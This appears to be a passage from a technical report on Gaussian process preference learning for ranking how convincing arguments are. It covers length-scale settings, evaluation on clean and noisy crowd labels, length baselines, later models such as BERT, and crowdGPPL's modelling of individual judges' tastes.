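In the 2018 tests, accuracy rose quickly with the first inducing points and then levelled off, so Simpson and Gurevych settled on 500. They chose the Matérn 3/2 kernel because it had done well on other tasks, and left comparisons with other kernels for later. The Matérn 3/2 kernel allows the score to change more abruptly between similar texts than the common squared-exponential kernel does.

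The choice of how to set the length-scales affects running time the most. With the median method, training on 31 topics to test on the remaining one took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer. Optimising the length-scales instead took about 2 hours. Over all 32 topics, that is roughly 5 hours with the median method and 64 hours with optimisation.

| | Median length-scales | Optimised length-scales |
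|---|---|---|
| Pairs predicted correctly | 79% | 80% |
| Rank correlation with the gold ranking (Spearman) | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Cross-entropy, where lower is better | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label, so confident mistakes increase it sharply. Optimisation therefore helped the model pick slightly more winners but made its probabilities worse, which suggests that it fitted some of the noise in the training topics. Simpson and Gurevych stopped the optimiser after 25 iterations, and every run reached that limit without finishing. Many length-scales had hardly moved by then, so an unchanged length-scale does not show that a feature is unimportant.

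Even the gain of one percentage point is uncertain, because the result depends on where K-means++ starts. Simpson and Gurevych trained the model 20 times on the same 31 topics with different random seeds and tested it each time on the remaining topic. The accuracy had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, or about 11 of the roughly 360 pairs in a typical topic. In the main experiments they trained once per topic. If other topics vary as much, independently of one another, an average over 32 of them has a standard deviation of about half a point from the seeds alone, so a one-point difference between two such averages could easily be luck.

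For most collections, two hours are better spent on several runs with median length-scales and different random seeds than on one run with optimised length-scales. Averaging the predictions from these runs also removes some of the variation between them.

### How a fit goes wrong

When there are many features, the most likely fault is that the length-scales are too short. This shrinks the kernel values almost to zero, so the model can fit its training labels and still give every argument on a new topic a score near 0 and every new pair a probability near 50%. The quickest check is to look at the kernel values between a few dozen arguments before fitting. Rare words can also make a length-scale too short. If a word pair is missing from more than about 71% of arguments, most pairs of arguments both have a count of zero, so the median difference is zero, and so is a length-scale based on it.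 A program therefore needs a minimum length-scale.

In 2019, Simpson and Gurevych dealt with the large number of features by multiplying the median length-scales by 20√D, where D is the number of features. For small differences r, the Matérn factor is about 1 − 1.5r², so two arguments at the median distance on every feature have a kernel value of about e^(−1.5/400), or 0.996, whatever D is. A value this close to 1 can still work because only differences between scores affect the labels, and a small s can widen them. With s at 0.01, the expected value under the prior they used for simulated data, the difference between the two arguments' scores has a variance of 0.75, compared with 1 for the noise.

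Long length-scales can make the rows of K_MM nearly identical, so that the computer can no longer invert the matrix reliably. BoTorch, a library for optimisation with Gaussian processes, adds a small number to the diagonal and increases it until the matrix is usable. If this fails, it stops with an error. Frequent corrections suggest that the length-scales are too long or that some inducing points nearly coincide.

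Having too few inducing points is harder to notice. An argument's labels can affect its score only through the inducing points, so an argument that resembles none of them stays near 0 even if it has won thirty comparisons. Arguments that share a nearby inducing point get similar scores even when comparisons between them clearly favour one. To detect this, a builder can compare each training argument's score with its record of wins, then double the number of inducing points and see whether the ranking changes.

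The method is somewhat prone to overconfidence. Variational inference minimises a divergence that penalises q much more for covering scores the posterior rules out than for missing scores it allows, so q tends to be too narrow. The model also treats the length-scales as known and assumes that the noise in each comparison is independent. In one 2018 result, GPPL with only word embeddings as features predicted 71% of pairs correctly. However, it gave such high probabilities to some wrong predictions that its cross-entropy was 1.12, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every pair a probability of 50%.

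Accuracy alone would not have revealed this. A better check is to group held-out pairs by predicted probability and see whether the favourite wins about 90% of the pairs in the 90% group. If it wins only 75%, the builder can use a separate set of labels to shrink all the predictions towards 50% without changing the ranking.

### What to replace today

The features are the first thing to change. In 2018, averaged GloVe embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, reached 71% accuracy. The 32,010 linguistic features reached 78%, and the two together 79%. Current language models can turn a whole argument into one vector of several hundred to a few thousand numbers that reflects the order and context of its words. Using these vectors would remove most of the kernel computation and the need for thousands of hand-built features.

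However, the new vectors are often meant for finding texts on the same subject, so a careful argument for Raffles and a rant for Raffles could have similar vectors. GPPL would then pull their scores towards each other. The vectors should be tested on labelled pairs to see whether they separate good arguments from bad ones within a topic.

Good vectors also allow a simpler kernel. If k(x, x′) is the sum of the products of matching entries, the score is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and GPPL becomes a Bayesian regression on the difference between two vectors. With 1,000 entries, the program infers 1,000 weights regardless of the number of arguments, so it needs no inducing points. However, this model cannot represent effects that depend on combinations of entries.

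A neural network like the one Potash and colleagues trained on web passages can replace the Gaussian process altogether. Training such a network usually means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss

−Σ log σ( f(winner) − f(loser) )

where f is the network's score for a text and σ is the logistic curve. Developers of chatbots use the same loss for reward models, which predict which of two replies people will prefer. The cost of a pass through the data grows in proportion to the number of labels, and the network can adjust its features to the task, which GPPL can't do. But the score gaps can grow without limit when the labels never conflict, as in Bradley-Terry without a dummy opponent, so training needs a penalty on large weights or an early stop.

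Bayesian reward models add the measure of uncertainty that such a network lacks. One approach trains several networks and uses their disagreement as the measure. Another keeps the network's features fixed and infers a distribution over the weights of its last layer. This is the Bayesian regression just described, usually with the logistic curve in place of Φ. Its uncertainty grows with the size of the feature vector, not with the distance from the training data, so its uncertainty can be low for an unfamiliar text, whereas GPPL with a Matérn kernel returns to its prior.

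Evidence from other tasks gives some guidance on which model to use for arguments, but doesn't settle the choice. In ranking jokes and metaphors, standard neural rankers performed very poorly when labels were few. Combining GPPL with a neural ranker adapted to small datasets raised rank correlations by about 15% over the previous best results. That suggests keeping the Gaussian process when labels are scarce, although jokes are much shorter than most arguments. The aim in the preferential optimisation studies mentioned earlier is to find one best option, which doesn't require an accurate ranking of the rest. Reward models learn from judgements of chatbot replies, where readers may care most about correctness and following instructions, while judges of convincingness were told to ignore whether a claim was true. A builder should hold out whole topics and compare a few of these models on accuracy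 and cross-entropy.

Rebuilding the 2018 software is probably not worthwhile. The original code, UKPLab's *tacl2018-preference-convincing*, depends on TensorFlow 1.1.0, and update requests from 2022 are still open. Benavoli provides a newer library, prefGP, with his tutorial. BoTorch also includes a pairwise model, but it uses the Laplace approximation, which becomes slow with many thousands of arguments. For larger collections, a builder can use general software for Gaussian process classification with inducing points, because GPPL can be rewritten as a model of pairs with the covariance given in the previous section.

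## Checking the ranking: results on clean, noisy and scarce labels

Simpson and Gurevych tested GPPL on topics missing from its training data, because a model that can only rank arguments people have already compared saves little work. They trained each model 32 times, using 31 of the 32 topics in UKPConvArg1 each time and testing on the one left out, as Habernal and Gurevych had done in 2016. With the cleaned labels, each round has about 11,300 training pairs and 364 test pairs.

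Each debate supplies two topics, one for each side, and only one is left out at a time. A model tested on arguments for mandatory physical education has therefore trained on the arguments against it. Leaving out both sides would be a stricter test of how well a model performs on a new debate.

### Measures of success

Accuracy is the share of test pairs for which the model's predicted winner matches the reference label. Cross-entropy also penalises confident mistakes. A useful model must score below 0.69, the cross-entropy from assigning a probability of 50% to every pair.

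Two measures compare whole rankings. Kendall's τ takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total. A τ of 0.5 therefore means the same order for 75% of pairs. Spearman's ρ compares positions:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an argument's positions in the two rankings, and n is the number of arguments. Because d is squared, one large error lowers ρ more than several small ones. If a ranking of 33 arguments is perfect except that the first and last are swapped, ρ is 0.66. Many small errors spread over the list could give the same ρ, but they would matter much less to someone who reads only the top few arguments. A count of how many of the reference's top five also appear in the model's top five would be useful to that reader, but the 2018 experiments include no measure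 of this kind.

### Clean and noisy labels

The clean labels come from the 2016 pipeline, which combined five votes on each pair. For the noisy test, Simpson and Gurevych trained the models on a single raw vote per pair, including contradictory ones, and compared the predictions with the same clean labels. All the models in the table use both the linguistic features and the word embeddings.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Cross-entropy, clean | Spearman's ρ, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Cross-entropy, noisy | Spearman's ρ, noisy |
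|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPPL, optimised length-scales | 80% | 0.51 | 0.67 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPPL, median length-scales | 79% | 0.47 | 0.65 | 77% | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Scores from the preference likelihood, then an SVM | 78% | 0.51 | 0.63 | 75% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Gaussian process classifier | 81% | 0.43 | cannot rank | 73% | 0.53 | cannot rank |
| SVM | 79% | 0.47 | 0.48 | 70% | 0.58 | 0.43 |
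| Neural network (BiLSTM) | 77% | 0.57 | 0.43 | 73% | 0.55 | 0.30 |

With clean labels, the methods pick the more convincing argument about equally well. GPPL's one-point lead over the SVM could be luck, given how much its results vary with the random seed. The significant gain in accuracy that Simpson and Gurevych report (p = 0.043) is over an SVM without word embeddings, which reached 78%. Toledo and colleagues ran the published code and could not reproduce the results for optimised GPPL or the Gaussian process classifier. They reported the problem to Simpson and Gurevych, but it was still unsolved when Toledo and colleagues published their paper.

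The rankings differ much more. GPPL has a ρ of 0.67 and a τ of 0.50, compared with 0.48 and 0.34 for the SVM. These τ values mean that GPPL put about 75% of pairs in the same order as the reference, and the SVM about 67%.

Most of this gain comes from better training scores rather than from the Gaussian process. The third method in the table trains an SVM on scores inferred with GPPL's formula for a judge's choice, while the ordinary SVM is trained on PageRank scores. Changing the scores raises ρ from 0.48 to 0.63, and the Gaussian process adds another 0.04. PageRank scores are probably a poor target because they add up to 1 within each topic. An argument's score therefore depends on how many others the topic has, and a few very weak arguments can take up much of the total.

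The noisy test provides stronger evidence for GPPL. GPPL's accuracy fell by only two points, even though it learned from about 17,000 votes, compared with the 85,000 needed to produce the clean labels. The SVM lost nine points and the classifier eight. The method that shares GPPL's formula for choices again came close to it, losing three. GPPL's ranking worsened more than its accuracy, with ρ falling from 0.65 to 0.54, so the extra votes still help someone who is collecting labels to rank arguments.

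However, Simpson and Gurevych also report that the classifier had a slightly higher area under the ROC curve (AUC) than GPPL on noisy labels, at 0.86 against 0.84. AUC is the chance that a model gives the first argument a higher probability of winning in a pair it won than in a pair it lost. If the predictions for won and lost pairs form two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.86 corresponds to an accuracy of about 78% at the best cut-off. The classifier's accuracy was only 73%, so it probably separated the pairs well but used the wrong cut-off. GPPL can't have this problem, because swapping the two arguments always turns a probability p into 1 − p. Averaging the classifier's predictions over both orders might have recovered much of the difference.

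### Starting with almost no labels

In active learning, the model selects which pairs people label next. In Simpson and Gurevych's simulation, each model started with two random pairs. The simulation then repeatedly added labels for the two pairs with the least certain predictions and retrained the model, until it had 400 labels.

GPPL reached an average accuracy of 70% with 100 labels, which would have cost about $6.50 at the 2016 rate. The SVM and the neural network did not reach 70% even with 400 labels, and the neural network got worse after the first 100. Simpson and Gurevych suggest that it overfitted the small sample and became confident in some wrong predictions. Labelling only the pairs a model is uncertain about never corrects such mistakes.

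The experiment shows that GPPL learns more from few labels than these two methods do, but not that choosing the pairs helped, because it did not include GPPL trained on 100 random pairs. It also left out the two other methods based on the same kind of statistics, which would have been the closest competitors.

### What the models got wrong

Simpson and Gurevych read the arguments that GPPL misjudged most often with one set of features but not with the other. With linguistic features alone, GPPL ranked arguments too low if they made a logical point in bad spelling or grammar, and too high if they were cleanly written but took no clear side. With word embeddings alone, it ranked very short arguments and ones full of capitals and exclamation marks too high. Each set of features therefore compensates for some of the other's errors, which is consistent with the better results from combining them.

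Even the combined model underrated short arguments that used "I think", "why?" or "don't know" in a rhetorical question. Writers who are really unsure use the same words, and neither set of features distinguishes the two uses.

A later and much stronger model made some of the same mistakes. Toledo and colleagues took BERT, a neural language model that Google had trained on large amounts of text, and trained it further on argument pairs. In one pair about banning fossil fuels, BERT ranked a tidy argument about making room for alternatives in the market above a misspelled one about acid rain that judges had preferred.

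Simpson and Gurevych also asked whether GPPL was less certain when it was wrong. They report a mean "Shannon entropy" of 0.129 for its correct predictions and 2.443 for its errors, compared with 0.188 and 1.583 for the SVM, and conclude that GPPL's probabilities reflect uncertainty better. But the entropy of a two-way prediction can't exceed 1 bit, the value at 50%, so 2.443 must be something else, possibly the cross-entropy. If so, any model's correct predictions would average below 0.69 and its errors above it, by definition. GPPL's higher figure for errors would then mean that it was more confident than the SVM when wrong, typically giving about 91% to the wrong argument, compared with about 79% for the SVM.

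### What the references leave out

The accuracy figures come from an easier test than real use. The cleaned set leaves out ties, uncertain labels and cycles, and keeps 69% of all pairs. Without cycles, a single list of scores can reproduce every label in a topic, so a model with one score per argument could in principle reach 100%. This favours GPPL's central assumption, that each argument has one such score, and means that the test on clean labels could not have shown the assumption to be wrong. The classifier does not make that assumption and was still more accurate on clean labels. The cleaning also makes every method look more accurate. If GPPL picked the winner in 80% of the clean pairs and did no better than chance on the rest, its accuracy over all pairs would be about 71%.

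Another weakness is that the reference ranking comes from PageRank, which Simpson and Gurevych themselves criticise for its handling of cycles. Because this ranking is faulty, a model that predicted exactly how convincing readers find each argument would still score below 1, by an unknown amount. But the choice of reference can't easily explain GPPL's lead over the SVM, because the SVM was trained on PageRank scores, which should have given it an advantage in this test.

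The same data can provide a better reference ranking. Judges compared nearly every pair of arguments within a topic, so the share of comparisons each argument won would give a reasonable ranking without PageRank. A Bradley-Terry fit to the raw votes would also show how far apart the arguments are.

Rank correlations from different papers may not be comparable even when they use the same reference. Habernal and Gurevych pooled the arguments from all topics before calculating ρ and got 0.40 for their SVM. Simpson and Gurevych calculated ρ for each topic, averaged the results, and got 0.47 for an SVM with linguistic features.

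### Longer arguments usually win

Always choosing the longer argument requires no training and picks the winner in 77% of the clean pairs. This is better than the 70% that GPPL reached with 100 labels, and equal to GPPL's result after training on 17,000 noisy votes. Every other method in the noisy test did worse than this length baseline.

In 2017, Potash and colleagues compared this length rule with trained models topic by topic. Its accuracy correlated at 0.96 with that of the 2016 SVM, so the SVM did well on almost exactly the topics where longer arguments tend to win. They concluded that the SVM had mostly learned to judge arguments by length. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because two methods can have similar accuracies without agreeing on individual pairs, but it is plausible because many of the SVM's more than 30,000 features grow with length.

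Length may also explain why two methods that used word embeddings scored so differently. GPPL with averaged embeddings and no other features got 71%, well below the length rule. Potash and colleagues summed the embeddings instead, fed the sum to a small neural network, and reached 82.5%. A sum grows with the number of words in an argument, but averaging removes that information. The network also adapted the embeddings to the task, so length may not explain the whole difference.

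That 82.5% is higher than any accuracy in the 2018 paper, which came out a year later. Simpson and Gurevych had measured their progress against the 2016 SVM. GPPL contributed a good ranking and resistance to noise, but it never had the highest accuracy at predicting which of two arguments is more convincing.

### Later models and benchmarks

The differences between the methods are clearer on the pairs that Toledo and colleagues collected, where the two arguments differ in length by at most 20%. The table gives each method's accuracy on both collections.

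| Test pairs | Longer argument | GPPL | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKPConvArgStrict | 76% | 79% | 83% |
| Pairs of similar length | 55% | 71% | 80% |

GPPL beats the length rule by only three points on the older pairs, but by 16 on pairs of similar length. BERT's leads are seven and 25 points. Both models clearly learned something besides length, though most of it did not show in the results on the older corpus.

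BERT ranked arguments less accurately than GPPL. Toledo and colleagues trained a version to predict the PageRank scores, and it reached a ρ of 0.59, compared with GPPL's 0.65. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, got 0.62 and 0.63 with two further versions. They also list higher results for two other neural networks, 0.67 for Gleize and colleagues' network, which learns directly from pairs, and 0.69 for Potash, Ferguson and Hazen's. So GPPL's ranking stayed close to the best for a few years, even though its features were out of date. Learning from comparisons seems to have mattered more here than a better language model.

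Gretz and colleagues then scored arguments individually instead of comparing them in pairs. For 30,497 short arguments on 71 topics, they asked ten people per argument whether they would recommend it for a speech, and turned the answers into a score. On topics kept out of training, BERT's predictions correlated with these scores at 0.52 or 0.53, depending on how they combined the answers, and argument length at only 0.21 or 0.22. When they tested the model on just the best and worst tenths of the arguments, its correlation rose to between 0.71 and 0.73. Leaving out the middling arguments made the same model score higher, much as leaving out close contests does in the clean pairs of UKPConvArg1.

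The broadest recent test is *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), which put 33 argumentation datasets into a common format and tested eleven large language models on them. Judging argument quality was among the hardest skills, and larger models did little better at it than smaller ones. The best result was a macro F1 of 0.477, averaged over nine tasks, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with four worked examples in the prompt. Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each possible answer, then averages over the answers. Four of the nine tasks have more than two possible answers, so the average can't be compared with a chance level of 50%.

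The tasks in which a model compares two arguments are closer to the subject of this report. Ajjour and colleagues made one from Gretz and colleagues' arguments by pairing arguments on the same topic and counting the higher-scoring one as better. None of the three models whose results they break down scored above 0.546, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

The labels partly explain the poor results, because any difference in score counted, however small. Gretz and colleagues had asked people to compare some of their arguments directly. When the scores differed by no more than 0.25, people's choices matched the scores in only 66% of pairs, even excluding pairs on which judges were split. When the scores differed by more than 0.75, the choices always matched. Careful human judges would therefore also have done poorly on many of ArgBench's pairs.

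Some models also had trouble with the form of the question. When asked whether the first argument was better or worse than the second, Mistral-22b answered "better" in 89% of 3,000 pairs. Always giving the same answer yields a macro F1 of about 0.33, and Mistral scored 0.35 and 0.39 on two of the three comparison tasks.

ArgBench doesn't include UKPConvArg1, so its results can't be compared directly with GPPL's. GPT-4.1 is also well behind the best models of late 2026. ArgBench is better evidence of how hard such a benchmark is to build than of what current models can do.

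### Checking a ranking without correct answers

Someone who has just collected votes on a new set of arguments has no gold labels, but can still check whether a model works by holding some of the votes out of training.

If the model has to rank arguments in new debates, the builder should hold out whole debates for testing, with both sides together. If it only has to order arguments that judges have already compared, holding out pairs is enough, but all the votes on a pair must stay together because otherwise the training data would contain part of the answer.

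Accuracy on raw votes will look low because judges disagree. Suppose they split 80 to 20 on every pair. A model that always picks the majority's favourite then predicts 80% of votes correctly, and one that picks it in 80% of pairs predicts 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. To estimate the achievable accuracy, the builder can predict each judge's vote from the majority of the other judges on that pair, and compare the model's accuracy with the result.

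The uncertainty of the result depends mostly on the number of topics. The accuracy of Habernal and Gurevych's SVM ranged from 66% to 90% across the 32 topics, so the standard error of the average is about 1.1 percentage points. Treating the 11,650 clean pairs as independent would give 0.4 points, which is far too low. With only five topics, the standard error would be about 2.8 points. A builder choosing between two models should compare them topic by topic to cancel out the differences in difficulty.

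The next check, calibration, also needs raw votes. If each reader has a 70% chance of preferring an argument, the majority of five readers will prefer it 84% of the time. A model that correctly predicts 70% will appear underconfident when tested against majority verdicts. The 2018 noisy experiment had this mismatch because it trained the models on single votes and tested them on combined ones. Its cross-entropies therefore do not measure how well GPPL would have predicted one reader's choice.

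Splitting the judges tests the ranking itself. The builder divides them at random into two groups, fits a ranking to each group's votes, and correlates the two. It is better to divide the judges than the votes, so that one person's habits don't affect both halves. Each half contains only half the data, and the Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability R of the full set from the correlation r between the halves:

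R = 2r / (1 + r)

Gretz and colleagues split the ten answers for each argument into two groups of five, and the scores from the two groups correlated at 0.42. This gives an R of 0.59. Even a model that knew the underlying scores exactly would correlate with the ten-person scores at only about √0.59, or 0.77. BERT's 0.52 is about two-thirds of that limit, so it is better than it first appears.

A ranking can be stable even when agreement on single pairs is low. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) collected crowd judgements of which of two participants in a dialogue was more persuasive. Agreement was only 0.188, yet the ranking of the 22 participants was highly stable. Each position in a ranking depends on many comparisons, so individual disagreements partly cancel out.

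A shared bias, such as a preference for long arguments, does not cancel out. The last check therefore compares the model with a rule that always picks the longer argument, first on all the held-out votes and then on pairs whose lengths differ by less than 20%. If the model is close to chance on those pairs, sorting the arguments by word count would give much the same ranking without a model.

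## When judges differ: separating mistakes from personal views

The 2018 version of GPPL ignores who gave each label, so it treats a careless judge the same as a careful judge with unusual tastes. Suppose two workers each judge 40 pairs, and each pair contains a personal story and a set of statistics. Most readers prefer the story in 20 pairs and the statistics in the other 20. The first worker chooses at random, and the second always picks the story. Both agree with the majority about half the time, even though the second worker's choices are entirely predictable.

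Low agreement between judges does not by itself show why they differ. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* attributes the low agreement between its judges to persuasiveness being subjective rather than to noise, but careless clicking would also lower agreement. Evidence of a personal view has to come from a consistent pattern in one judge's choices.

### One accuracy per worker

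Chen and colleagues, whose dummy opponent keeps Bradley-Terry scores finite, designed it for a larger model called CrowdBT. It gives each worker k an accuracy η between 0 and 1:

P(worker k picks A over B) = η × P(A ≻ B) + (1 − η) × P(B ≻ A)

The probabilities on the right come from the Bradley-Terry formula. If readers in general prefer A 80% of the time, a worker with η = 0.9 picks A with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. A worker with η = 1 picks A 80% of the time, so even a perfect worker sometimes chooses the weaker argument. At η = 0.5 the probability is 50% for every pair, and at η = 0 the worker reverses the usual preference and picks A 20% of the time.

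A worker's accuracy, η, determines how far their votes move the scores. When two arguments have equal scores, a vote's effect is proportional to 2η − 1. A vote from a worker with η = 0.9 has 80% of the effect of a perfect worker's vote, and one from a worker with η = 0.6 has 20%. At η = 0.5 the vote has no effect, and below 0.5 it counts as evidence for the argument the worker rejected.

Unlike MACE, CrowdBT does not assume that each pair has one true label. If two arguments have nearly equal scores, every worker has about a 50% chance of picking either, so a dissenting vote is weak evidence about the worker's reliability. The model learns η mainly from pairs with very different scores, where a good worker should rarely dissent.

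The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the scores with the accuracies fixed and estimating the accuracies with the scores fixed. It can converge on the wrong answer, because reversing the ranking and replacing every η with 1 − η leaves the probability of the labels unchanged. Chen and colleagues avoid this by starting every worker at η = 1, which works if most workers are reasonably good. In a simulation with an average accuracy of 0.67, CrowdBT put 87% of pairs in the right order, compared with 80% for ordinary Bradley-Terry. With an average of 0.33, the same starting point produced a nearly reversed ranking, with only 11% of pairs in the right order. Setting each worker's initial η from their results on five pairs with known answers raised this to 90%.

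The gain on real data was smaller. Chen and colleagues had 624 workers compare the reading difficulty of 491 documents that already had reference grade levels. CrowdBT ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for ordinary Bradley-Terry. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting Bradley-Terry gave 66.9%, so discarding the split votes lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

### What a single accuracy misses

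CrowdBT would estimate an η of about 0.5 for both workers in the opening example, and so disregard both. The second worker's votes contain information about which stories and statistics appeal to a certain kind of reader, but the model cannot represent it. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, criticise CrowdBT for the same limitation with workers who, for example, favour whatever appears on the left of the screen. They also point out that people who prefer what the majority rejects need not be spammers or malicious.

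The factorBT model assumes that a worker sometimes judges the items and sometimes reacts to irrelevant features of the task, and it estimates how strongly each worker reacts to each feature. This suits screen position, which has nothing to do with the arguments. The model is harder to apply to length or emotional language, because the analyst has to decide in advance that these features are irrelevant, and many readers would disagree.

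*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also describes each worker with one number, a competence β between −1 and 1. It multiplies the score difference by β before applying the logistic curve. For a pair that most readers decide 80 to 20, a worker with β = 0.5 picks the favourite 67% of the time. As the gap between the arguments grows, this probability approaches 1, whereas in CrowdBT it never rises above η. The newer model is more realistic for a worker who struggles with close pairs but recognises a terrible argument. In both models, though, a worker can only follow, ignore or reverse the common ranking, so neither can represent someone who ranks the arguments in some other order.

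### A shared score and personal departures from it

Simpson and Gurevych developed crowdGPPL for this purpose. It gives argument x a separate score for each judge u:

f(x, u) = t(x) + w₁(u)v₁(x) + w₂(u)v₂(x) + … + w_C(u)v_C(x)

The first term, t(x), is the score shared by all judges. Each v is a latent component, a property on which judges' tastes may differ, and each w is the weight a judge gives it. A weight can be negative, so a property that attracts one judge can put off another. The probability that judge u picks argument a over argument b is Φ(f(a, u) − f(b, u)), as in the 2019 version of GPPL.

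The following example has one component, which is positive for arguments based on statistics and negative for those based on personal stories. Judge 1 has a weight of 1 and judge 2 a weight of −1.

| Argument | Shared score | Component | Judge 1's score | Judge 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, statistics | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B, a personal story | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| C, a bare insult | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

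The shared ranking is A, B, C. Judge 1 agrees with it, but judge 2 ranks them B, A, C. The shared scores alone give A a 58% chance of beating B, but the chance is 88% for judge 1 and 21% for judge 2. Both judges rank C last, so judge 2's votes against C are good evidence about C. CrowdBT would reduce the influence of those votes too, because judge 2 disagrees with the shared ranking of A and B.

The model infers all of these numbers from the votes. The shared score and the components are functions of an argument's text, each with its own Gaussian process prior. A new personal story would therefore get a component value close to B's, and the model would predict that judge 2 will like it. If the data include facts about the judges, such as their age, a further kernel makes similar judges likely to have similar weights. Without such facts, a judge's weights depend on that judge's own votes,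 although everyone's votes help to determine the components. Simpson and Gurevych fit the model with SVI.

Before a judge has voted, the expected value of each of their weights is zero, so the model predicts the shared ranking. Its predictions depart from that ranking only as votes accumulate, because it keeps a probability distribution over each weight. Many later methods for adapting chatbots to their users have a similar structure but keep no such distributions. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) argues that these methods personalise unreliably because they treat each user's weights as exactly known.

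The analyst names each component by reading the arguments at each end of it, so a label such as "statistics against stories" is an interpretation. The scores also do not determine a component's sign or scale, since they stay the same if we reverse the sign of the component and of every judge's weight on it, or double the component and halve the weights.

crowdGPPL also has no equivalent of η. It assumes the same amount of noise in every judge's votes, so a random clicker's votes still affect the shared scores. Multiplying each judge's score differences by a competence like β would let a model represent both carelessness and taste, but it would then have to estimate one more number for each judge from the same few votes.

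### The argument experiment

Simpson and Gurevych tested crowdGPPL on the noisy sample of UKPConvArg1 from their 2018 experiments, again holding out one topic at a time. The sample's 16,927 votes, one per pair, came from 1,442 workers and covered all 1,052 arguments. They measured how well each model recovered the crowd's combined verdicts and ranking, and how well it predicted the choices of individual workers. They compared crowdGPPL with GPPL and with a version of CrowdBT that uses a Gaussian process to score unseen arguments.

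| Method | Consensus accuracy | Consensus τ | Personal accuracy | Personal τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crowdGPPL | 79% | 0.53 | 72% | 0.33 |
| GPPL | 77% | 0.50 | 71% | 0.31 |
| CrowdBT with a Gaussian process | 75% | 0.45 | 69% | 0.30 |
| crowdGPPL without the shared score | not tested | not tested | 68% | 0.23 |

crowdGPPL came first on all four measures, and the improvements in Kendall's τ were statistically significant. They were also small. A τ of 0.53 means that 76.5% of pairs are in the same order as in the reference ranking, compared with 75% for GPPL. The one-point gain in personal accuracy is no larger than the differences that random starting points could produce in the 2018 experiments. crowdGPPL's probabilities were slightly worse than GPPL's, with a cross-entropy of 0.52 against 0.51 for the consensus and 0.58 against 0.56 for individuals.

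Other changes to the set-up raised τ more than modelling the judges did. On the same noisy sample, GPPL's τ rose by 0.10, from 0.40 in 2018 to 0.50 in 2019, after Simpson and Gurevych changed the length-scales and other parts of the set-up. CrowdGPPL, which models the judges, added 0.03.

CrowdBT did worse than GPPL, which has no information about the workers. This suggests that carelessness was not the main reason workers disagreed in this dataset. That would make sense, since Habernal and Gurevych had already read the workers' reasons and rejected the worst submissions. But workers gave fewer than 12 votes each on average, so CrowdBT may have underestimated some workers' accuracy by chance and given their good votes too little weight.

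The shared score was most useful for workers with few votes. Removing it from crowdGPPL lowered personal accuracy from 72% to 68% over all workers, but made no difference for those with more than 50 training pairs, for whom both versions reached 74%. GPPL reached 72% for these workers, so crowdGPPL led by two points, compared with one point over all workers. Only about 31 workers in each test had that many pairs.

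### Why sushi is different

crowdGPPL did much better at predicting which kinds of sushi people like. Simpson and Gurevych used data in which each person had ranked ten kinds, and turned the rankings into pairwise labels. Besides GPPL, which gives everyone the same scores, they tested a separate GPPL model for each person. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Data | Training pairs per person | GPPL | Separate GPPL for each person | crowdGPPL |
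|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 5 | 65% | 67% | 71% |
| 100 people | 20 | 65% | 83% | 84% |
| 5,000 people | 10 | 65% | 75% | 76% |

With 20 pairs per person, crowdGPPL scored 19 points higher than GPPL, and τ rose from 0.31 to 0.79. A separate model for each person did almost as well, so most of the gain came from giving each person their own scores. Learning from other people's tastes helped most when there were only five pairs per person.

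The two tests differ in too many other ways to conclude that people differ about sushi and agree about arguments. Ten kinds of sushi form 45 pairs, so 20 labels cover almost half of them, and the test uses the same ten kinds. A worker's 12 votes are scattered over a collection of a thousand arguments, and the test arguments come from a topic the model was not trained on. The sushi labels also contain no contradictions, because each person's labels all come from one ranking. The sushi data record what people like, whereas the workers judging arguments were told not to express their own position.

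The argument test may have hidden differences caused by workers' views of the subject, which Simpson and Gurevych expected to affect workers' judgements. If someone's religious belief affects how they judge arguments about God, their votes on school sports provide little evidence of that. The test held out one topic at a time, so the model's only direct evidence of a worker's view of that debate came from any votes the worker gave on the opposing side. A test that held out some of each worker's pairs within every topic would have a better chance of detecting such an effect.

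More votes per person may not be enough either. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) similarly split the weights into shared and personal ones in a model of which chatbot replies people prefer. One of their datasets, Community Alignment, included 200 people who had judged a median of 225 pairs each. Setting every personal weight to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and personal weights gave no gain even for people with at least 250 pairs. The shared weights alone beat the original reward model by three points.

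Eldagla and colleagues' controls make it unlikely that the method failed to work. When they added artificial preferences to PRISM, their other dataset, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong personal preferences with the number of labels available there, though it could still miss weak ones or ones that its text features do not capture. In the argument data, too, personal preferences may be weak, or averaged word embeddings and grammatical counts may not distinguish the arguments that divide readers from those that do not.

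It is also unclear how much of the remaining error any model could remove. Suppose workers would reverse their own choice on a fifth of the pairs when asked again. A worker who picks the same argument 89% of the time gives two different answers about 20% of the time, so no model could predict more than about 89% of these workers' votes. Researchers could estimate this limit by showing each worker a few pairs twice, some days apart.

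### Whom does the argument convince?

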